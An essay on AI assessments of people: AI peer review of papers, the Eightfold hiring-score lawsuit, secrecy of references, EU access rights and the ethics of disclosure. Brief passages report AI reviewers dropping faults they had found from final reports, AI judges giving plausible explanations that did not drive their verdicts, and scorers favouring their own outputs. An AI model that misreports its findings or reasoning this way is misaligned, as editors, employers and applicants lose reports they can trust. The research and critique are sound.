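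*Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) compared human reviews from ICLR 2025 with reviews that a language model wrote from the full papers. The humans more often raised high-level weaknesses, which fits the complaints at AAAI-26. But the human reviewers also asked more questions that guided revision, while the model's reviews contained more explicit argument and explanation. One possible reason for the disagreement with AAAI-26 is that AAAI-26 used a specially built system with separate stages for checking different aspects of a paper.

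### Planted errors and generous scores

Opinions of a review don't show whether it caught the paper's mistakes. Biswas and colleagues therefore had an AI plant 783 errors in copies of papers from the previous year's conference. Reviews produced with a single request caught 43 per cent of the errors, and reviews from the full AAAI-26 system caught 64 per cent.

The full system did best on errors of correctness, catching 76 per cent. Of the errors about a paper's significance, the stage devoted to that subject caught 53 per cent, but only 45 per cent appeared in the final review. The system had found some problems and then left them out, and an author or editor who read only the final review could not have known this.

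Two older open-weight models did far worse in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), which planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. In one, the abstract gave a speed-up of 2.5 times, but the results showed 2.25. The models caught 12.1 per cent of the errors with an ordinary request, and 22.2 per cent when they were also told to check claims against the results, tables and figures. The errors, papers and systems all differed from those at AAAI-26, so the gap between the two results doesn't measure how much AI reviewers have improved.

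The two models' scores were almost useless for choosing between papers. Human reviewers gave average scores of 3.4 out of 10 to clearly rejected papers, 5.4 to borderline ones and 6.8 to clearly accepted ones. With only the text as input, the models' averages for all three groups fell between 7.0 and 7.2.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models' ratings with human ratings of 898 conference papers. Most of the models rated papers too highly, especially weak papers, and Llama-3.3-70B's ratings exceeded the human average by 1.5 to 2.4 points. But GPT-5.4 scored papers from two ICLR conferences about half a point lower than people did. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.4, so anyone relying on an AI reviewer's scores should measure the bias of the model they use.

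### Selling the same tool to authors and editors

Some AAAI-26 respondents liked the idea of AI helping authors before submission. A company could sell such a tool to authors and also to journals, which would use it to assess submissions. The authors' version would be formative and the editors' version summative, but both would have to judge the same manuscript.

As with the admissions essay, the authors' and editors' versions could differ in their advice and wording but should agree on how serious each fault is. Authors may prefer a tool that praises their work, though, so the company has a commercial reason to make the authors' version too kind.

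The tool should mention a possible fault more readily when the authors can reply. Suppose it estimates a 50 per cent chance that a paper's statistical test is invalid, and missing a fault does the journal 2 units of harm. If the editor will pass the question on to the authors, a false alarm wastes a little time and does 1 unit of harm. By the rule used for the trainee bookkeeper, the threshold is then 1/3, so the tool should raise the matter. If the editor might reject the paper without asking, a false alarm could do 6 units of harm. The threshold is then 3/4, so the tool should not raise it. A right of reply therefore lets the tool be almost as open about its doubts with the editor as with the authors.

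Both kinds of customer may read too much into a report that finds nothing wrong. Suppose 30 per cent of papers contain one serious error and the tool never raises a false alarm. The table applies the detection rates from the two experiments:

| Reviewer | Share of errors caught | Chance of an error after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Alharbi's models, ordinary request | 12% | 27% |
| Alharbi's models, told to check | 22% | 25% |
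| AAAI-26 test, single request | 43% | 20% |
| AAAI-26 test, full system | 64% | 13% |

A clean report from Alharbi's models would lower the chance that a paper contains an error only from 30 to 27 per cent, which is too small a change to be worth reporting. Even with the best system, more than one in eight papers given a clean report would still contain a serious error. The real figures could be better or worse, since planted errors may be easier or harder to find than researchers' own.

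The editor's check becomes less useful if authors have already used the same tool. If every author runs the full system and fixes whatever it finds, the share of papers with a serious error falls from 30 to about 11 per cent. But the tool has already missed the remaining errors and will probably miss most of them again. The editor would then learn very little about any particular paper from a clean report. The editor would do better to use a different model, or to ask human reviewers to focus on the kinds of error the tool tends to miss.

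The early check could also help an author who wants to deceive the journal. If the tool reports that two tables contradict each other, a dishonest author could alter one to match the other instead of going back to the data. The company might hold both drafts and be able to see the change. But if editors could search earlier drafts, honest authors would have the same reason to be cautious as employees with an AI coach. The company could instead release drafts only for a formal misconduct investigation, and tell authors so in advance.

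An AI reviewer has no identity to protect, so it can give the authors every scientific criticism it gives the editor. It may need to report suspected fraud to the editor privately, but the editor should investigate before acting on the report. The company providing the AI reviewer has a conflict of interest if it earns money from both authors and journals, and it should disclose this to both.

None of these studies tested whether a model judges the same paper differently for its author and for an editor. Alharbi used one model as both reviewer and editor, but the editor's task was to turn two AI reviews into a decision, and the experiment never varied who would read the review. The model's decisions matched the conference's in 60.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as a simple rule that accepted any paper with an average AI score of at least 6.

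A direct test could use Alharbi's planted errors, because the researcher already knows what is wrong with each paper. The model would write one report for the authors and another for the editor, and the researcher would compare which errors each report mentioned and how serious it made them sound. The researcher would also ask the model separately how likely each error was to be real, to see whether its judgement differed between the two readers or only its report did.

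## AI reports on job applicants who cannot read them

A rejected job applicant often gets one sentence, such as "we chose someone else", even if the employer has a score, a ranking and a paragraph about them. When a journal rejects a paper, the researchers at least get the reviewers' reports. Job applicants can't learn from an assessment they never see, or point out its mistakes. Two American applicants have gone to court over this.

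### The suit against Eightfold

Eightfold AI is a Californian company whose software helps large employers, including Microsoft and PayPal, sort job applications. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the company on 20 January 2026. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), relies mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 US law that gives people rights over reports that companies compile about them for lenders, insurers and employers.

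Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. She applied for two senior jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and didn't get an interview. Bhaumik, a project manager with over ten years' experience, applied to Microsoft and received an automated rejection two days later.

The plaintiffs say Eightfold gives each applicant a Match Score for a particular job, from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. The software first compares the applicant's CV with the job description. It then estimates, among other things, the applicant's likely future job titles, how similar their past employers are to this one, and how closely the applicant matches people who have done the job well. A model trained on tens of millions of past applications combines these estimates into a prediction of success. According to the plaintiffs, employers typically look only at applicants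 with high scores, so a low score can end an application before anyone reads it.

They also allege that Eightfold adds information the applicants never supplied, such as social media profiles, location data and internet activity. It allegedly uses this information to infer people's attitudes, intelligence and behaviour. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives "team player" and "introvert" as examples of the labels.

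Many of the complaint's allegations about the two women's own data rest on "information and belief", a lawyers' term for things their clients think are true but can't yet prove. Neither woman states her score or shows that it caused her rejection. This makes the complaint weak evidence about what Eightfold did, but the women could hardly be more specific about reports they can't see.

The plaintiffs say the Act entitled them to:

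- a separate written notice that the employer would obtain a report, and the chance to refuse permission
- a copy of the report before the employer rejected them because of it
- the information on file about them, and its sources, if they asked
- an investigation and correction of anything they disputed

None of these is a right to feedback, but an applicant who gets a copy of a report to check for errors can also use it to improve, so a summative report would also have a formative use. Kistler seems to want to do both. She complained to the New York Times, in a remark quoted by the National Law Review, that "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issues".

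### Whether Eightfold writes reports or sells software

In *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool used by Microsoft* (2026), an Eightfold spokesperson disputes the facts, saying that the tool uses data that candidates intentionally share or that customers provide, and that the company doesn't "scrape social media and the like". The complaint cites Eightfold's privacy policy as confirmation that the company takes professional data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, so part of the dispute may be about what counts as social media.

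Eightfold also says that candidates can view and correct errors, according to HR Brew's *AI-powered hiring platform Eightfold AI faces lawsuit over hiring data* (2026). That would answer part of the complaint, but an applicant who can correct the dates of an old job may still not know that the employer saw a score of 2.

The main legal question is whether Eightfold is a "consumer reporting agency", which the Act defines as a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to third parties. After the case moved to a federal court in California, Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In its reply brief of 9 July, Eightfold added that it doesn't compile dossiers from outside sources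 or sell reports (summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). There are no reports of a ruling since then.

In *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, Polenberg (2026), a business lawyer, sides with Eightfold. Polenberg argues that the employer is responsible because it controls the decision, and that legislatures should decide whether to regulate the software. But an employer may know little about how the score was produced, in which case it couldn't explain or correct the score without Eightfold's help.

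The plaintiffs rely on guidance that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, published in 2024. In it, the bureau said that a company supplying scores to employers could be a reporting agency if it used data from other sources, such as public websites or its other customers. The bureau withdrew the guidance in May 2025, as FindLaw notes. The withdrawal doesn't change the Act, but the plaintiffs no longer have an official interpretation in their favour.

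The result may therefore depend on where the data came from, which matters much less to the applicant. If PayPal had built its own model and given Kistler's CV the same score, she would know just as little about how she was scored, but the Act would probably not help her, because no outside company would have supplied a report.

Even if the plaintiffs win, they might learn less than they hope. When someone asks a reporting agency for their file, the Act lets the agency leave out "risk scores or predictors", and Eightfold could argue that a Match Score is one. That exception doesn't apply to the copy of the report that an employer must give an applicant before rejecting them. Pauline Kim, an employment law professor whom Kulp interviewed, expects that applying the Act would make employers more open about using these tools but wouldn't provide enough transparency to ensure the tools are fair.

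Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* describes newer rules from American states. Colorado will impose notice and disclosure duties from January 2027, and California's privacy agency finalised rules in 2025 on automated decisions, including employment decisions.

### What reference letters show about secrecy

Employers read confidential assessments of applicants long before they had software to write them, usually in letters from former bosses or teachers. A candidate might never learn of an unfair criticism in a letter, and the writer might conceal a serious fault from the employer.

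*Kadlec Medical Center v. Lakeview Anesthesia Associates*, which a US appeals court decided in 2008, is about an employer that hired a doctor without knowing of a serious fault. Robert Berry, an anaesthetist in Louisiana, lost his job after colleagues suspected him of taking the painkiller Demerol and found him unfit for work. Two doctors from his practice wrote him glowing references that did not mention why he had left. One called him "an excellent clinician". Kadlec, a hospital in Washington state, hired him, and a patient in his care suffered catastrophic brain damage during a routine operation. Kadlec settled with her family for $7.5 million and then sued the people who supplied the references.

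The court treated the two doctors differently from the Louisiana hospital where Berry had worked. The hospital had ignored Kadlec's detailed questions and sent only the dates he was on its staff. The court held that the hospital had no duty to volunteer more and that its letter wasn't misleading. The doctors had no general duty to write anything either, but once they chose to recommend Berry, they had to avoid giving a false impression. The court found that their praise was misleading.

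This is close to the difference between withholding information and misleading someone, because the doctors' letters gave Kadlec reason to think Berry was safe and the hospital's letter did not. The hospital's silence was lawful, but it may still have been wrong when patients were at risk. An AI that summarises references for an employer could turn either kind of letter into "no concerns raised", which would make the hospital's bare list of dates as misleading as the doctors' praise.

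People usually defend confidential letters of recommendation as franker. Since 1974, American students have had a legal right to see the letters in their college records, but they can waive it. In *Letters of Reference* (1984), Stephen Ceci and Douglas Peters found that professors wrote less favourable letters when students couldn't read them. Those letters weren't necessarily more accurate, since secrecy also protects a referee with a grudge. But the result fits the leniency of managers and hospital supervisors, who have to face the person they assess.

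Students are also less free than they seem when choosing whether to waive access to their letters. David Shaffer and colleagues found in experiments in the 1970s and 1980s that people choosing between applicants tended to favour those whose letters were confidential. A student who keeps the right to read a letter may therefore be at a disadvantage, even if the letter is honest. Job applicants who could opt out of AI scoring would have the same worry, and Kistler and Bhaumik say opting out would have made their own applications less competitive.

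An AI doesn't need secrecy to be frank, because it won't have to face the applicant afterwards. If a model softens a report when told that the applicant will read it, the model should be fixed. The case for confidentiality is stronger for human opinions in the same file. A former boss who writes that someone "needs close supervision" may stop making such comments if the software quotes them to the applicant.

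### Rights to see and to understand an assessment

European law gives applicants more help, whether or not an outside company compiled the assessment. In the leading case, Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an open-book exam four times and asked to see his script. The accountancy institute refused, saying the script wasn't personal data. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that both his answers and any comments the examiner had written on them were his personal data, since the comments recorded an opinion of his performance and could affect his career.

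By the same reasoning, "poor communicator, 2 of 5" is the applicant's personal data, even though it is an opinion and the employer wrote it for its own use. An applicant can normally ask for a copy under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

The court said Nowak couldn't use the right to rectify data to change a wrong answer into a right one. But a candidate could ask for a correction if someone had mixed up two scripts, or if the written comments didn't accurately record the examiner's evaluation. Similarly, an applicant could object that AI software had analysed another person's interview, or that its summary had turned an interviewer's "nervous at first" into "poor communicator". The employer still wouldn't have to agree that the applicant communicates well.

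The GDPR also limits when a computer alone may make a decision that seriously affects someone. When it may, the person is normally entitled to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies on it heavily. This makes it harder for an employer to avoid these duties by having a recruiter click "reject" beside every low score. It also means that a vendor in Eightfold's position could have duties in Europe that it denies having in the United States.

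A right to an explanation is of little use if the explanation is a page of formulas. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian woman, whose phone company had refused her a contract because of an automated credit check, was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. The credit agency didn't have to publish its algorithm. If it claimed that an answer would expose trade secrets, it had to show those secrets to a regulator or court, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

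The EU's AI Act also regulates the systems themselves. It treats most AI that filters job applications, evaluates candidates, or monitors and assesses employees as high-risk. In education, the high-risk category includes AI used for admissions, exam scoring and evaluating what pupils have learned, even if the result only guides their further learning. A student who privately asks a chatbot to improve a job application is in a different position, since nobody is using the answer to select or grade them.

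| AI Act rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Ban on AI that infers emotions at work or in education, with medical and safety exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Main duties for high-risk AI in employment and education, including human oversight and telling people that AI is helping to decide about them | 2 December 2027 |

The second date was originally 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone it. The Act also lets people ask whoever used a high-risk system for a clear explanation of its role in a decision that harmed them, and of the main elements of that decision. This right is in a separate chapter from the postponed duties, and whether people can use it before those duties begin is debatable. Until then, applicants in the EU will mostly have to rely on the GDPR.

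### Could the employer say it openly?

The law determines what an employer must disclose, but an employer can obey it and still treat people badly. Philosophers have proposed testing secrecy by asking whether the policy could continue if it were made public. This test doesn't depend on the country or the source of the data.

Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a plan affecting other people's rights is unjust if it can succeed only in secret because everyone would resist it once it was announced. A company that invited applicants to "practice interviews" and secretly used the recordings to reject them would fail this test, because nobody would practise if they knew about the policy.

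Kant also pointed out that a plan can pass the test and still be unjust, because someone with enough power doesn't need to hide it. For example, a company with 500 applicants for each job could announce, "Software will score you and you will never see the result," and most people would still apply because they need the work.

In *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok asks whether a deception could be justified openly to reasonable people, including those who would be deceived. Applicants' need for a job doesn't count as their agreement. They may reasonably ask why they can't see the score, and the employer must have an answer. In *Secrets* (1982), Bok says that secrecy, unlike lying, isn't presumed to be wrong. But people who keep a secret need a stronger justification the more power they have over those it concerns.

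Thomas Nagel makes the best case for saying less in "Concealment and Exposure" (1998). He argues that people can live together only because they leave many of their thoughts about each other unspoken. If they said everything, they would have to respond to every dislike and disagreement. This reticence isn't dishonest as long as everyone knows the convention. A guest who says "lovely to see you" to a tedious colleague deceives nobody, because nobody takes the remark as a report of the guest's feelings.

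Rejection letters are a convention of this kind. Few applicants read "we had many strong candidates" as a factual claim about the other candidates. The convention also spares someone who wanted the job from reading a stranger's list of their defects.

But Nagel's defence applies better to the letter than to the score. Applicants know that recruiters have unspoken opinions, but they may not know that a program rated their communication or that the rating decided the outcome. A convention can't excuse hiding something that people don't know exists. Nagel is also mostly defending silence about things people don't need to settle with each other, whereas an applicant and an employer do have something to settle if the score is based on a mistake.

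### "We chose someone else"

Suppose someone applying to join a customer complaints team records a video interview, and the AI rates them "poor communicator, 2 of 5" in its report to the employer. The applicant then gets an email that reads "we chose someone else". Whether the email is honest depends on what happened between the report and the email.

If a manager interviewed the applicant and preferred another finalist, the email is true and gives her roughly the right idea. It leaves out the criticism, but she knows that it gives no reasons. If the software rejected her before anyone compared her with the person hired, the email is still true but suggests a comparison that never happened. "Your application did not pass our first stage, which uses automated scoring" would be accurate and no harsher. If the employer cancelled the vacancy and hired nobody, the email is a lie.

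If she then asks whether her interview was the problem, the employer can decline to discuss individual results, as long as it tells everyone the same thing. But it can't say the interview was fine just to be tactful, because she might then spend the next month rewriting her CV and go into another video interview with the same fault.

The employer's side of the report should also describe the few recorded answers the AI saw rather than judge the applicant as a person. "In two of three answers, she didn't explain how the complaint was resolved" is better than "poor communicator." The employer could use that sentence to decide, and the applicant could use it to prepare for her next interview. She could also reply that the recording had cut off after 60 seconds, which "poor communicator" would give her no reason to mention.

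Both could read the same sentence, though the applicant's copy might add advice and put the score at the end. Her copy doesn't have to come with the rejection. An email that says "software assessed your interview, and you can see its report here" lets her choose whether and when to look. This preserves most of what is valuable in Nagel's reticence without keeping the report secret.

### Objections to showing the report

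The most familiar objection to showing applicants these reports is that the reports would become less frank, and research on reference letters gives this some support. The objection has little force for the AI's own assessment. For human references, the employer could tell the applicant the substance of a criticism without revealing who made it, or rely on it only after giving the applicant a chance to respond. Britain's data protection law goes further in protecting referees by exempting confidential employment references from the right of access.

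Employers also worry that applicants will game the criteria. If applicants learn from the report that the software rewards the phrase "stakeholder management", they will soon use it in every paragraph. This is a good reason not to publish the exact weights, but a weaker reason to hide a result after the decision, particularly if the criterion is a real skill. An applicant who learns to explain how they resolved a complaint has become better at describing the job, and perhaps at doing it.

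Keeping reports from applicants doesn't prevent gaming, since applicants already have AI models write their letters. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates, 50 for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored them. The scorers consistently preferred letters from certain models. Letters from two small models that applicants can run free on a laptop did worst, and several scorers favoured their own letters. In the worst combination, about two of every 25 strong candidates lost their place to a weaker candidate because of the choice of writing model. These preferences shrank considerably, but didn't disappear, when the scorer also saw the candidate's CV.

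A rejected applicant couldn't tell from her own report that her letter would have scored higher if a different program had phrased it. Every fact in the report might be correct. Comparisons between candidates can hide other errors. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models on invented job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. It found no reliable differences by the race or gender that a name suggested, but when models ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained about a tenth of a place on average. The effect is small, but it has nothing to do with merit, and the applicant's file would contain no error to correct.

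Letting applicants read their own reports therefore can't replace testing by someone who sees many applications. The employer or an outside auditor can shuffle the order of candidates, or have two models rewrite the same letter, and check whether the scores change.

Other people's privacy limits what a report can include. If there were two finalists in a small profession, "the other candidate had managed a larger team" might identify the winner, while a ranking of 212th out of 300 reveals nothing about anyone else. The employer can usually avoid the problem by leaving out the comparison and describing how the applicant did against the job's requirements. Similarly, under the GDPR, the right to a copy of one's personal data must not harm the rights of others. Protecting other people's privacy is a reason to remove some lines, but rarely to withhold the whole report.

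Explaining decisions to 300 rejected applicants at 15 minutes each would take staff 75 hours, or about two working weeks, which used to be a strong objection to doing it. An AI that has already assessed everyone can write the 300 explanations with little extra work, but they may not be true. The AI judges in earlier experiments often failed to mention a date or label that had changed their verdict. A hiring model asked afterwards why it gave a 2 may likewise produce a plausible reason that had no influence on the score. It is safer to send applicants the record made during the assessment, including the data used, the scores for each criterion and the passages behind them, than a new explanation. People would then be needed mainly for disputes. If 5 per cent of the 300 applicants ask for a review and each review takes an hour, the reviews would take 15 hours.

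Some employers stay silent because they fear that any reason they give will help the applicant sue. The risk is real, since a careless sentence can lead to a baseless lawsuit. But this argument for silence is strongest when the true reason is unlawful, so it fails Bok's test, because an employer could hardly defend it to the applicants themselves.

### When the evidence is too thin

A report that the applicant can read and dispute may still claim more than the evidence supports. Suppose 20 per cent of applicants for the complaints job are poor communicators. A poor communicator gives a halting answer 60 per cent of the time, and a good one does so 30 per cent of the time, because of nerves. One halting answer then raises the probability that the applicant is a poor communicator from 20 per cent to only 33 per cent:

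(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 / 0.36 = 1/3

After two halting answers the probability is 50 per cent, and after three it is 67 per cent. These figures assume that each answer is independent evidence. If a faulty microphone spoiled all three, the second and third add almost nothing to the first, and the AI's estimate should stay near 33 per cent. Someone who sees only "2 of 5" cannot tell which of these cases applies.

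An applicant can also get a low score by leaving something out. "I calmed the customer down and sorted it out" doesn't show how an applicant handles complaints, while "I told him to stop wasting my time" suggests they handle them badly. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) builds this distinction into a procedure for job interviews. A model checks an answer against three criteria and labels the evidence for each as positive, negative or insufficient. Software then checks that any quotation the model relies on appears in the answer. The applicant advances if all three criteria have positive evidence and doesn't advance if any has negative evidence. Otherwise the system defers, making no recommendation.

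The system also checks whether its recommendation depends on how an answer is worded. The model assesses standard, conversational and concise versions of the same answer. If the versions mean the same thing but don't all lead to the same recommendation, the system defers.

Alsayed compared the full procedure with simpler ones on 216 invented answers. No real candidates took part, so Alsayed checked the results against reference decisions made with AI help.

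| Method | Answers decided | Answers deferred | Decisions that differed from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, deferring in the middle range | 154 | 62 | 3 |
| Positive, negative or insufficient evidence | 200 | 16 | 9 |
| Full procedure with quotation and stability checks | 184 | 32 | 7 |

The simple average disagreed with the reference least often, in about 2 per cent of its decisions, but left the most answers undecided. The stability check deferred 11 answers that the system would otherwise have decided, and 10 of those decisions had agreed with the reference. If a company used such a check, most of the extra interviews would only confirm what the AI had already concluded.

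The test is less informative about thin evidence than it first appears. Of the 216 answers, 72 were written to leave out information needed for a decision, but the full procedure deferred only 32. Since 177 of its 184 decisions matched the reference, the reference must include decisions on at least 33 of those 72 answers. Either the writing model included more information than it was told to, or the reference includes decisions that should have been deferred. Human interviewers would have to read the answers to find out which.

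An AI should say that the evidence is too thin when it could reasonably support a score either above or below the employer's minimum. If applicants need a 3 and the recording is compatible with anything from 2 to 4, the AI should report that range and say what would narrow it, such as a short phone call. If the range is 1 to 2, more evidence might change the score but not the decision, so it is reasonable to stop there. How wide the range must be to justify another interview depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do, as it did for the trainee bookkeeper. Even plentiful evidence can be irrelevant. For example, forty minutes of fluent video does little to show whether someone can write a clear reply to an angry letter.

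Deferring a decision helps an applicant only if the company follows up. Alsayed's full procedure defers about 15 per cent of cases, so at that rate a company with 1,000 applicants would have about 150 people to call. If it has time for only 20 calls and quietly drops the other 130, it has rejected them under the label "insufficient evidence". The company would do better to ask all 150 for one more written answer. It should tell those it still can't assess that it ran out of time, so that they don't conclude they did badly.
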